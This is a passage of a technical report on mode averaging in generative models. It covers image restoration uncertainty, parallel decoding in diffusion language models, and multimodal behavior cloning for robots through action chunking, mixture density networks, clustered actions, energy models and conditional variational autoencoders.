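A sharper reconstruction can be worse if it hides uncertainty. Suppose that, given a damaged medical scan, the probability of a small lesion is 30%. The posterior mean shows a smudge at 30% of the lesion's contrast. Posterior sampling shows a clear lesion in 30% of runs and healthy tissue in the rest. A doctor who sees only one sample can't tell that another run might have shown the opposite. Similarly, if a character on a blurred license plate could be "B" or "8", a sharp restoration shows an investigator only one of them. Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field that may need low distortion more than realism.

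Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) tried to formalize this objection in *Looks Too Good To Be True*. They measure uncertainty by the *entropy power* of the restoration error, which for a single number is the variance of a bell curve with the same entropy. The *inherent uncertainty* is the entropy power of the original given the damaged input, so it measures what the damage destroyed. They prove that if a restoration method has perfect perceptual quality, the entropy power of its error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. Their definition of perceptual quality is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's, because the distribution of outputs must match that of the possible originals for each input, not just overall. Rescaling the noisy observation by 0.71, which counted as perfect above, does not meet this definition.

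In the steering example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.04, far below the variance of 1.01, because entropy power depends on the number and width of the narrow clusters, not on the distance between them. If the model samples a side at random, the error can fall near −2, 0 or +2, and its entropy power rises to 0.16. Steering straight and always steering right both give exactly 0.04, because shifting a distribution doesn't change its entropy. The measure therefore increases with randomness in the output, not with invention itself, so a restoration model that always filled in the same false lesion for a given scan would not raise it.

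Entropy is hard to estimate for images, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound based on the spread of the errors. They tested models that enlarge images or fill in missing regions. No model had both low uncertainty and high perceptual quality, and the more realistic outputs contained more false detail. These results support the tradeoff for general-purpose images, but the tests didn't measure how often a doctor or investigator would be misled.

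Blur is also an unreliable sign of uncertainty. The posterior mean can show the same smudge for a 30% chance of a distinct lesion as for a faint lesion that is certainly there. Showing several samples side by side would separate the two, since a distinct lesion would appear in only some of the samples, while a faint one would appear in all of them.

### Why word order of prediction matters in text

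Drawing each pixel independently from its own distribution would replace the blurred edge at the start of this section with speckle, because neighboring pixels could take values that imply different boundary positions. Drawing words independently causes the same problem in text generation.

Most language models avoid mode averaging by writing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. They draw the first token, then compute the probabilities of the second given the first. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Mexico City" 40% of the time, "New York" 35% and "New Delhi" 25%. The model starts with "New" 60% of the time. After "New", the probability of "York" is 58%, "Delhi" 42% and "City" zero.

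A model that predicts both words at once and independently has only the separate probabilities. The first word is "New" with 60% or "Mexico" with 40%, and the second is "City" with 40%, "York" with 35% or "Delhi" with 25%. Multiplying them gives:

| Answer | Correct probability | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 40% | 16% |
| New York | 35% | 21% |
| New Delhi | 25% | 15% |
| New City | 0% | 24% |
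| Mexico York | 0% | 14% |
| Mexico Delhi | 0% | 10% |

Nearly half the answers are wrong, although the probabilities for each word are exactly right. Always taking the most probable word produces "New City" every time, so every answer is wrong. Probability still falls between the modes, even though no numbers are averaged and every word is real.

The cause is again a model class that can't represent the target. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025), which uses "New City" as an illustration, describes a lower limit on the forward KL divergence of such a model. The limit is the *total correlation*, which is the sum of the entropies of the separate words minus the entropy of the whole phrase. For the three cities it is 0.97 bits. Neither a larger network nor more data can reduce it.

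Translation researchers met the problem first, and *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) named it the "multimodality problem". The paper compared predicting words independently to having a panel of translators each supply one word without hearing the others. "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, so the panel may produce "Danke Dank". Mixed translations often repeat words, as in "Tonight I ate pizza tonight", an example from *On the Information Redundancy in Non-Autoregressive Translation* (2024). *Mask-Predict* (2019) reduced repetitions and improved translation quality by letting a model revise its translation over several passes, so that later predictions could depend on earlier ones.

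Diffusion language models revived the issue. They start with every position masked and fill in several at each step, which can be much faster than writing one token at a time. Kang and colleagues tested them on tasks where they could calculate the total correlation. One task was to shuffle a queue of customers into random order. With four customers and two names filled in per step, even an ideal model succeeds only 3/4 × 1/2 = 37.5% of the time, because it may put the same person in both positions. Filling in all four at once succeeds about 9% of the time.

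The model LLaDA 1.5 followed this pattern. It was nearly perfect at shuffling when it filled in one token per step, but its accuracy fell to zero as the number per step grew. Replacing the customer at a stated position has only one right answer, so its total correlation is zero. On that task, LLaDA 1.5 was below 50% accurate with one token per step but lost little accuracy when it worked in parallel. After further training on both tasks, it reached nearly 100% on replacement, even in parallel, but still failed at shuffling in parallel, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, was also nearly perfect at reversing a queue but failed more often at shuffling as the queue grew.

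Losses on ordinary benchmarks can be just as large. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) reports that a model called Dream solved 42.7% of Python programming problems with two tokens per step, 17.7% with four and 3.1% with eight. On school mathematics, LLaDA-2.0 mini fell from 89.6% with two tokens per step to 49.8% with eight. Unlike the queue tasks, these tests can't separate the effect of independent prediction from other weaknesses.

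A common remedy is to fill in only the positions where the model gives one option a high probability. This works for shuffling. No name is likely at any position until only one name remains, so the model slows to one name per step. The remedy fails when the task is to replace one random customer out of five. Each position is 80% likely to stay unchanged, so with a threshold of 70% the model fills in all five at once and replaces nobody. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead estimates how strongly positions depend on each other and fills in the least dependent ones together.

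To address this problem, Kawamura and colleagues feed back a weighted average of the numerical representations of the likeliest words at each undecided position, combined with that of the mask, instead of the mask alone. In small tests with phrases such as "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars", this shifted probability away from mixtures like "Harry Wars". The average is harmless because it is only an input to the next step, and the model still outputs actual words. On the programming problems, Dream's score at four tokens per step rose from 17.7% to 32.3%, still below the 42.7% it reached at two tokens per step without the method.

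The most accurate diffusion language models have lost most of their speed advantage. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the diffusion models closest in quality to ordinary language models usually generate text in short blocks. One of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, performs best with blocks of four tokens, filling in one token per step.

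## Averaged demonstrations in behavior cloning

A blurred photograph is a finished output, but a robot's blended action moves the robot, and the next action has to start from wherever that leaves it. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, used behavior cloning to teach a pair of robot arms tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control. Their procedure has the usual three stages:

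1. *Record.* A person moves two small arms by hand, and two larger arms copy the motion. Fifty times a second, the system stores an observation (four camera images and the larger arms' joint positions) together with an action (the smaller arms' joint positions, which serve as targets for the larger ones). An attempt lasts 8 to 14 seconds, which gives 400 to 700 pairs, and most tasks used 50 attempts.
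2. *Regress.* A network learns to predict the person's actions from the observation.
3. *Run.* The robot feeds its current observation to the network, carries out the predicted action, observes the result and repeats.

Conflicts enter the dataset when nearly the same observation is recorded with different actions. If the loss and model class allow only one predicted action per observation, regression blends the recorded actions.

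### Where the conflicting actions come from

Different people do the same task differently. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, in which one operator moved the arm across the table and then down to the nut, while another moved down and then across. Averaging their first actions gives a diagonal movement that neither operator made.

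A single demonstrator can also face equally good choices. In one task from *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022), a robot has to push two blocks into two squares in any order. The program that generated the demonstrations started with the red block half the time and the green block otherwise. Averaging those first movements sends the arm toward the gap between the blocks.

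Pauses in demonstrations create conflicting examples because the scene stays the same while the action changes. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that people opening a drawer stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling, perhaps to make sure of the grip. If an operator always waits nine steps and pulls on the tenth, nine of the ten actions recorded for that view are to stay still. A policy trained with squared error learns the mean action, so it starts pulling at once at a tenth of the normal speed, while one trained with absolute error learns the median action, which is to wait, and never pulls. Zhao and colleagues saw robots pause indefinitely in some states when the policy predicted one action at a time. If the length of the pause varies between recordings, even a policy that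 counted the steps would have conflicting examples.

The operator may also see something that the policy doesn't receive. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked novices to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. Some saw the hand on screen as a set of points, and the points on the thumb and index finger brightened within 8 cm of the mug. An operator who closes the fingers when the points brighten is acting consistently. But a policy that doesn't receive this cue, and can't judge the distance well from its own input, is trained on examples of both closing and not closing for what looks like the same view.

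The novices who used this display produced the most successful demonstrations, 441 out of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for those who saw the ordinary hand. But a policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded only 46.3% of the time when it received a depth camera's view and the joint positions, the lowest figure for the three displays. When Yamaguchi and colleagues instead gave the policy the positions of the hand points and of two points on the mug, it succeeded 57.3% of the time, the highest figure. The same change of input made almost no difference for the display that emphasized every point on the hand. The two policies also had different architectures, and each display had only six novices, so the result is suggestive at best.

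### What running the policy in a loop adds

A policy's mistakes change its later inputs, unlike those of a classifier labeling separate photographs. In the steering example, a car that steers straight for a few moments ends up close to the obstacle and centered on it. No recording contains that view, so training gave the network no example of how to steer from there.

Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar with a real robot arm that had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. Their first policy learned from 15 demonstrations by one person who always tilted the pan forward, and it succeeded 60% of the time. New people then added five demonstrations each, and some of them tilted the pan sideways. After retraining, average success fell to 30%. In one failed run shown in the paper, the retrained policy moved the pan both sideways and forward.

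Averaging may not explain the whole drop. On the nut task, demonstrations from the least compatible operator cut the success rate of a policy trained with squared error from 13.3% to 7.3%. They also cut the success rate of a mixture density network, which can represent two modes, from 8.0% to 4.7%.

Even small errors can grow when a policy's actions affect its later inputs. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an average error of ε per step can reduce reward by an amount proportional to 2^H × ε over H steps, even when the physics is smooth and predictable. Over 20 steps, the factor 2^H is about a million. The loss grows much more slowly, in proportion to H², when each action is a target position that the robot reaches almost exactly. More demonstrations usually reduce ε, but not the error from averaging at a fork.

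One way to limit drift is to record recoveries from it. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained a network to drive using two hours of simulated driving. For about 12 minutes, software gradually pushed the steering off course and the driver corrected it. The network was trained on the corrections but not on the pushes. Without those 12 minutes, the share of trips that reached their destination in the training town fell from 88% to 56%. Recoveries don't remove the conflict between demonstrations at a fork, though. If a car is drifting toward the middle of an obstacle, half the drivers will steer left and half right, so the average correction is still to go straight.

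### Choosing a side again at every step

A policy that can represent both modes might draw left or right at random in the same proportions as the drivers. Every action is then a proper turn, but the car acts many times a second and draws again each time. The chance that ten independent draws all agree is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. About two-thirds of the time they split 5–5 or 6–4, so the left and right turns mostly cancel and the average angle over the ten steps is within about 0.2 of straight ahead.

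This is the "New City" problem from the previous section, with steering angles in place of words. The probabilities are correct at each step, but the steps are sampled independently. Ten independent choices between two equally likely sides have 10 bits of entropy, while one choice held for ten steps has 1 bit, so the total correlation is 9 bits.

The problem appeared in the earliest work on neural-network driving. Codevilla and colleagues quote Dean Pomerleau's report from the 1980s that a network at a fork could output two very different directions, and that the steering would often oscillate between them. Shafiullah and colleagues likewise saw some policies keep switching between modes on the block-pushing task.

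The dithering stops once the car is so far to one side that every recording matching its view comes from a driver who went that way, because the conditional distribution then has only one mode. Suppose each draw moves the car one unit left or right, and the two groups of drivers become distinguishable three units from the center. A committed driver gets there in three steps, while a car that draws at random needs nine on average. In general, a distance of n units takes an average of n² steps instead of n, and the car may reach the obstacle before then. At ten times the control rate, each step covers a tenth of the distance, so the dithering takes a hundred times as many steps and lasts ten times as long.

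A pause at the drawer handle leaves no such trace because the view doesn't change. A policy that samples "pull" with probability 1/10 at every step will pull within the first three steps 27% of the time, perhaps before the grip is secure, and will still be waiting after 20 steps 12% of the time.

### Committing to a chunk of actions

With *action chunking*, the policy predicts the next k actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy runs again. In the steering example with k = 10, each training target becomes a list of ten angles, all near −1 or all near +1. A policy that can represent both kinds of list samples one and follows it for ten steps, and by then the car's position shows which direction was chosen. Chunking alone doesn't prevent averaging, because a policy trained with squared error would still return a list of ten zeros.

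Zhao and colleagues varied the chunk length on two simulated tasks. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly for longer chunks. They fixed the model's latent variable at zero when running the robot, so the same observation always produced the same chunk. The gain therefore can't be explained by chunking putting an end to random switching.

Lazzati and colleagues looked for other explanations. They compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which computes a new action at every step from an observation made several steps earlier, without committing to a sequence of actions. On 90 simulated tasks, the success rate was 68.9% with single actions, 89.2% with chunks and 94.0% with delayed actions.

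An old observation can help during a pause because it may show the arm still approaching the handle, which indicates how long the arm has been waiting. It can also help because it predates the latest errors. For a delay or chunk of k steps, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the worst-case error over H steps grows by a factor of at most about (k + 1)^(H/k) instead of 2^H. For H = 100 and k = 10, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰.

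On a harder set of tasks, a fixed delay performed worse than chunking. Picking a new delay at random for each step did nearly as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this improvement to an effect like that of combining several models. But their policies showed little multimodality, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when demonstrations split between distinct actions. Most of the tests also ran at 15 to 20 steps per second. At 50 to 60, where dithering should do the most harm, delayed policies could no longer match chunking.

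The cost of chunking is slower reaction. A robot that carries out 100 actions at 50 per second goes two seconds without responding to anything new. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, measured this on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, with random disturbances added to the robot's actions:

| How the robot used its predicted chunks | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
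|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the chunk before predicting again | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Predicted again at every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Predicted again at every step, with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Bidirectional Decoding draws many candidate chunks at every step and favors those that continue the previous plan. It also favors candidates that are closer to a well-trained policy's output than to a poorly trained one's. In the steering example, the chance that 16 candidates all fall on the wrong side is 1 in 65,536, so the car can stay on its side and still respond to new observations. The method roughly doubled computing time, and without noise it still did worse than carrying out whole chunks.

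Zhao and colleagues smoothed the motion with less computation by predicting a chunk of actions at every step and averaging the overlapping predictions for the current moment. But if one chunk goes left and the next goes right, the average is again a blend of the two. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why similar averaging lowered success on two of their seven tasks.

*Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (2025) instead keeps the current chunk as long as its next action resembles a newly predicted one, and otherwise replans. But with an even split between left and right, half of the new predictions would conflict with the plan even if nothing on the road had changed. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) stores predictions made at different times and selects among them, because a robot may need quick reactions in one phase of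 a task and consistency in another.

### Supplying the missing variable

A command can tell the policy which mode to use. In Codevilla and colleagues' work, the human driver pressed a button for left, right or straight on when approaching an intersection, and a fourth command meant "follow the road". The network had a separate output branch for each command, so the branch for left turns learned only from left turns. The loss was still squared error. During testing, a route planner supplied the commands.

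The network with commands completed 88% of its trips in the training town, compared with 20% for a network without them. Much of this gap would remain without averaging, because a car that isn't given its destination would rarely reach it even if it handled every intersection perfectly. The network without commands drove farther between collisions and lane departures (5.8 km compared with 2.3 km), which Codevilla and colleagues attribute to it taking the simpler route at each intersection.

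The form of the extra input also matters. The success rate was 78% when the network received the command as an ordinary input, which it could learn to ignore, but only 24% when it received an arrow pointing toward the destination. With the arrow, the car eventually left the road to take a shortcut.

Commands require someone to label the recordings, and a person or planner to choose a command during use. They also resolve only the choices that the set of commands covers. "Follow the road" doesn't specify which side of an obstacle to pass, and the goal of having both blocks in their squares doesn't specify which block to place first.

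*Observation history* can supply the missing variable without labels. Earlier frames show how long a pause has lasted or which way the car has been turning, so a policy that samples its actions can stay with its first choice. History can't help with that first choice because the drivers' histories are identical until they turn. A policy trained with squared error therefore still starts by going straight, which gives it a history that no driver produced.

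Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found that policies performed much better when they could use the history of earlier observations. On a task in which two simulated arms pass a hammer between them, a network with memory of that history succeeded 65.3% of the time after learning from six operators, compared with 11.3% for a network without it. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with history usually perform very poorly, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the history. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since Mandlekar and colleagues had 300 demonstrations for the hammer task and Lazzati and colleagues often had 50. History can also lead a network to copy its previous action instead of responding to the scene, a problem known as *causal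 confusion*.

### Recording one consistent style

Developers can also prevent the conflict by collecting demonstrations in a single style. Mandlekar and colleagues trained a policy without access to past observations to place a square nut on a rod. It succeeded 78.7% of the time with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, but only 52.7% with 300 from six people. Operator skill accounts for some of the difference. Training on 100 demonstrations from the two best of the six led to 58.7% success, compared with 22.0% for 100 from the two worst. Giving the policy access to past observations narrowed the gap between one operator and six from 26 percentage points to 6.

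One option is to train the demonstrators, as Sharma, Mohan and colleagues (2018) did in *Multiple Interactions Made Easy (MIME)* by giving each of them lessons. They also had other participants check every recording. These checks catch mistakes, but a reviewer might accept both a left turn and a right turn as correct. Filtering demonstrations by hand afterward is slow and unreliable, according to *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), partly because even experts find it hard to tell which strategies a robot can repeat. In the paper's example, a person picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that may slip when the robot tries it.

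Gandhi and colleagues coached people who were recording demonstrations. Each person first watched five of the demonstrations the existing policy had learned from. While the person recorded, an indicator turned red if the situation was familiar to the policy and the person's action differed too much from the policy's. Any action was acceptable in unfamiliar situations, so new people could still add useful variety. The system rejected a demonstration if more than 5% of its steps were incompatible, then showed the person the worst parts beside a compatible example.

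Success on the egg task rose from 30% with uncoached demonstrations to 85% with five coached demonstrations from each person. But there were only four participants, and all had recorded the uncoached demonstrations first, so practice may explain part of the gain. In the simulated nut task, where 16 people were randomly assigned to one of the two conditions, the difference was smaller (15.7% with coaching and 9.6% without).

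The drawback of a single style is that the first demonstrator's habits become the standard. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to pour cereal before milk. Their system would then steer every later demonstrator toward that order, including those who prefer to pour the milk first.

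## Mixtures, discrete choices and latent variables

Instead of recording one consistent style, developers can keep every style and train a model that can represent more than one mode.

### Mixture density networks

*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) proposed such a model for *inverse problems*, in which the goal is to find causes that would produce a given result. The first section's example of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand at a given point is an inverse problem.

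Suppose an arm with its base at (0, 0) has two links, each 1 unit long, and must place its hand at (1.41, 0). The first angle is the direction of the first link, and the second is the bend at the elbow. Angles of (45°, −90°) reach the target with the elbow at (0.71, 0.71), and angles of (−45°, 90°) reach it with the elbow at (0.71, −0.71). The average of the two settings is (0°, 0°), a straight arm with its hand at (2, 0), which overshoots the target by 0.59. A network trained with squared error on equal numbers of both solutions would learn that average.

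A mixture density network outputs a weighted sum of bell curves instead of a single answer. For each curve i, the last layer produces:

- a center μᵢ, which is a raw output of the network
- a width σᵢ, which is the exponential of an output and therefore always positive
- a weight αᵢ, which is the exponential of an output divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the curves, so that the weights add up to 1

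Two curves over the arm's two joint angles take eight outputs, because each curve has two center coordinates, one width and one weight. The probability density of an answer y given the input x is

p(y | x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) N(y; μᵢ(x), σᵢ(x)²)

where N is the bell curve's density. The loss is −log p(y | x), so this is still maximum likelihood, with a more flexible model class.

To see how training separates the modes, suppose two equally weighted curves for the steering example start at −0.2 and +0.2, each with a width of 0.5. For a recorded right turn of +1, the right-hand curve supplies 83% of the density and the left-hand curve 17%. Each center moves toward the recording in proportion to this share, called the curve's *responsibility*, times the center's distance from the recording, divided by the curve's variance. The right-hand curve therefore moves about three times as far, which raises its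 responsibility for the next right turn. At the end of training, each center is still an average, but almost entirely of the recordings on its own side.

The robot needs one action, and Bishop describes several ways to get one from the mixture. The mean of the mixture is the conditional mean that least squares gives, so it causes the crash in the steering example. Another option is the highest point of the density, which is usually close to the center of the tallest curve. Choosing the curve with the largest weight instead gives the most probable branch, which can differ from the tallest curve. For example, a curve with weight 0.2 and width 0.05 is twice as tall as one with weight 0.8 and width 0.4, although it accounts for a fifth of the recordings. Bishop notes that choosing by weight is less vulnerable to curves that sparse data have made too narrow.

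Choosing one curve also allows the angle to change abruptly. If the weight on the left curve falls from 0.51 to 0.49 as the view of the road changes, the chosen angle jumps from −1 to +1, even though the network's outputs all change smoothly.

Bishop tested the method on a simulated arm with links of 0.8 and 0.2, using 1,000 random joint settings for training and another 1,000 for testing. The root-mean-square error in the hand's position was 0.0578 for least squares and 0.0053 for a mixture of two curves. The least-squares errors were largest where the elbow could bend either way, because the network straightened the arm there, as in the example with unit links.

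### Why mixtures are hard to train

The network needs at least as many curves as modes, and developers rarely know the number of modes in advance. Bishop expected spare curves to do little harm, because the network could give them almost no weight or merge them with others. On a small problem with three branches, five curves worked about as well as three.

A bigger difficulty is that training may leave necessary curves unused. If two curves start with the same center and width, they have equal responsibility for every recording, so both settle at 0 and never separate. Random starting values break the tie, but not always by enough. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, cite a proof that the fits where training gets stuck have some combination of two faults: one curve covers several modes, or several curves share one mode.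 They call the resulting failure "mode collapse", but a wide curve centered between modes is mode averaging in this report's terms.

They tested this on data from two sine waves, where each point was equally likely to come from either wave. The ideal weights are half and half, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. With ordinary training, the average entropy over five runs was between 0.41 and 0.56 at each of the three learning rates tested. The averages and their spreads are what one would expect if one or two of the five runs put all the weight on one curve and the rest learned the even split. So the same network, data and loss can produce either averaging or two clean modes, depending on the random start.

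Their remedy changes the size of the training steps. The step for a center is normally divided by the curve's variance, so a curve wide enough to cover both modes moves slowly. Chen and colleagues multiply the step by the variance and divide it by the curve's weight, so wide or little-used curves move faster. This adds almost no computation, and it raised the average entropy to 0.693 at all three learning rates. The method did not use every spare curve. When ten curves were available to model images of each handwritten digit, the average entropy of the weights was 0.688, about that of two equally weighted curves.

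Widths can also become too small or too large. A curve with a weight of only 0.01, centered on one recorded angle and shrunk to a width of 0.000001, gives that angle a density of about 4,000, compared with 2 at the center of a properly fitted mode. Shrinking the curve further raises the likelihood without limit, although the network has only memorized one recording. When the variance is computed as the exponential of a network output, a large output can produce a number too large for the computer to store. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (2017) replaced this exponential with a function that has a fixed maximum. This prevents overflow, but the variance can still approach zero unless developers also set a minimum.

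Restricting the model to prevent such overfitting can bring back the first problem. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019), a paper on predicting future positions, reports that these networks usually need special regularization, which makes them lose modes.

### Correcting only the closest guess

Software that predicts where other vehicles will go often outputs a fixed number of possible trajectories without fitting a full distribution. One way to train it is to correct only the guess closest to what the vehicle did, a rule called *winner-takes-all*. For guesses a₁ to a_K and a recorded outcome y, the loss is

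min over k of (a_k − y)²

If the model in the steering example can make two guesses, the best pair is −1 and +1. The remaining loss is about 0.01, which comes from the scatter within each mode. A left turn in the training data changes only the left-hand guess, so it doesn't pull the right-hand guess toward the middle.

The rule can fail in several ways:

- *A guess may never win.* If the guesses start at 0 and 5, the guess at 0 is closest to every recording. It stays at the average, and the guess at 5 never receives a correction.
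- *There may be too few guesses.* Suppose a car at a junction is equally likely to turn left (−1), go straight (0) or turn right (+1). With two guesses, one covers a turn and the other averages the remaining two options, for example at −1 and 0.5.
- *The guesses don't show probabilities.* If only 1% of drivers go left, the best pair still has one guess on each side. The system needs a separate output that estimates how likely each guess is.
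- *Bad guesses cost nothing.* A trajectory through a wall adds nothing to the loss as long as another guess is closer to the recording.

A common fix for guesses that never win is to give the losing guesses a small share of each correction, but this brings back some averaging. If the winner receives 90% of the correction and the other guess 10%, the steering guesses settle near −0.8 and +0.8.

Evaluations that also count only the closest guess hide the last two problems. Chen and colleagues used such a measure to compare mixtures with ordinary regression on three datasets, scoring each mixture by its closest center and the regression network by its only answer. This gives the mixture an advantage that a robot would not have, because the robot must choose an action before it knows which center is closest.

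### Choosing a cluster, then adding detail

Fixing the clusters before training avoids the problem of guesses that never win. The Behavior Transformer of Shafiullah and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. Group all recorded actions into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centers so that each action is close to one of them.
2. Split each action into the number of its nearest center and an *offset*, the difference between the action and that center.
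3. Train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict a probability for each cluster and an offset for each center from the last few observations. Each recording corrects only the offset for its own cluster.
4. At run time, sample a cluster and add its offset to the center.

In the steering example with k = 2, the centers are −1 and +1, and the network learns how often drivers went each way. The offset adapts the turn to the scene. If k is too small, one cluster may contain two modes, and squared error on the offset averages them, as in ordinary regression, which is the case k = 1.

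The learned cluster probabilities can differ from the cluster frequencies in the demonstrations. Shafiullah and colleagues train them with the *focal loss*, −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the probability given to the correct cluster. This loss puts more emphasis on clusters to which the network currently assigns low probability. With γ = 2, the network would learn a 90/10 split between two clusters as roughly 70/30, so the robot would choose the rare option about three times as often as the demonstrators did.

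Their tests cover the block-pushing task from the previous section, a simulated kitchen, and simulated driving around a block by either of two routes:

| Method | Pushed both blocks into squares | Completed four kitchen tasks | Reached the driving goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error network | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Locally weighted regression | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Implicit Behavioral Cloning | 0% | 24% | 25% |
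| Behavior Transformer | 71% | 44% | 98% |

Locally weighted regression averages the actions recorded in similar situations. Both this method and the squared-error network could have averaged the two driving routes, yet they almost always reached the goal. Averaging therefore doesn't always cause failures when a dataset contains two routes. The clusters may not account for all of the block-pushing gain, because the Behavior Transformer received a history of observations and the squared-error network did not.

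Clustering actions also didn't make up for predicting them one at a time. Zhao and colleagues tested a Behavior Transformer on a simulated task of passing a cube between two robot arms. It succeeded 27% of the time when trained on scripted demonstrations and 1% when trained on human ones. Their own policy, which predicts chunks of actions, reached 86% and 50%. The Behavior Transformer's vision network was trained separately, so chunking may explain only part of the gap.

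A 2026 method from Lei and colleagues applies the same division to whole chunks. A small network compresses each recorded chunk and matches it to one of 64 learned prototypes. A classifier then learns to predict the prototype from the robot's observation. At run time, the robot takes the most probable prototype, and a generator related to the next section's flow models adds fine detail in one step.

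On 18 simulated tasks, average success was 72%, compared with 51% for each of the two best alternatives, a diffusion policy and a flow policy. Removing parts of the system showed what each contributed:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method, 64 prototypes | 72% |
| Fine detail without a chosen prototype | 56% |
| Prototype without fine detail | 1% |
| 8 prototypes | 61% |
| 1,024 prototypes | 58% |
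| 64 prototypes found by k-means | 70% |

Too few prototypes can't cover the variety of chunks, and too many make the classifier's prediction harder. The method used to find the prototypes made little difference. The demonstrations came from scripted programs and trained agents, not from groups of people with different habits, so the gain from choosing a prototype may have little to do with conflicting demonstrations.

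Always taking the most probable prototype stops the robot from switching at random, but it is deliberate mode collapse. If 60% of drivers went right, the car would go right every time.

### Scoring actions instead of producing them

Implicit Behavioral Cloning, a method by Florence and colleagues, has no output for the action at all. The network takes an observation o and a candidate action a, and returns a number E(o, a), the *energy*. Low energy means that the action resembles what the demonstrators did. The energies define probabilities:

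p(a | o) = exp(−E(o, a)) / Z(o)

Here Z(o) is the total of exp(−E) over all possible actions, which is usually impractical to compute. Training therefore compares the recorded action with a sample of other actions and lowers its energy relative to theirs. At run time, the robot searches for an action with low energy.

In the steering example, the energy has valleys at −1 and +1, with a ridge at 0. The search ends in one of the valleys, so it doesn't average the two actions. If a change in the view of the road makes the other valley deeper, the best action jumps to the other side, even though the energy changes smoothly.

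The method's weakness is that its search scales poorly with the number of action dimensions. Randomly drawn candidates cover a single steering angle well, but a chunk of 100 actions for Zhao and colleagues' two robot arms contains 1,400 numbers, and no practical sample comes close to covering that space. Training also relies on sampled actions, so the network may give low energy to bad actions that were never sampled.

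In Shafiullah and colleagues' tests, Implicit Behavioral Cloning reached a first block 98% of the time but almost never pushed it into a square. On Lei and colleagues' 18 tasks, it averaged 8% success, while a simpler, non-generative baseline averaged 15%. Both groups ran it as a competitor to their own methods, so better tuning might have improved its results. Even so, the results suggest that the ability to represent several modes isn't enough to make a policy work.

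### Conditional variational autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues' policy uses a continuous latent variable in place of a list of clusters. It is a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), which has three parts:

- The *encoder* is used only in training. It receives the recorded chunk of actions and the robot's joint positions, and returns a bell curve over the latent variable z.
- The *prior* is the distribution that z follows when there is no recorded chunk to encode. Here it is a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension.
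- The *decoder* is the policy itself. It receives the camera images, the joint positions and a value of z, and returns a chunk of actions.

In training, the decoder tries to reproduce the recorded chunk from a z drawn from the encoder's curve. Because the encoder has access to the recorded chunk, z can indicate whether the driver went left or right, which supplies the missing variable. The loss is

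reconstruction error + β × KL(encoder's curve ‖ prior)

The KL term keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior. Without it, the encoder could use values of z that the prior almost never produces, and the decoder would be untrained on the values it receives at run time.

Suppose the encoder maps left turns to a Gaussian centered at −0.95 and right turns to one centered at +0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two barely overlap, so the decoder can distinguish left from right more than 99.9% of the time, and the squared error falls from 1.01 to about 0.01. The KL term is 1.20 nats. With β = 0.1, the total loss is about 0.13, far below the 1.01 from ignoring z and steering straight. With β = 10, the total is about 12, so ignoring z gives a much lower loss.

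Even a well-separated code can fail at run time. The prior places 27% of its draws between −0.35 and +0.35, a range that the encoder used only about 2% of the time. The decoder was trained on few values in that range, so it may return anything between a left turn and a right turn.

Zhao and colleagues avoid sampling by fixing z at 0, the mean of the prior, when they run the robot. If the left and right codes lie on either side of 0, as in this example, 0 is the least informative value.

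### How much information the latent variable needs

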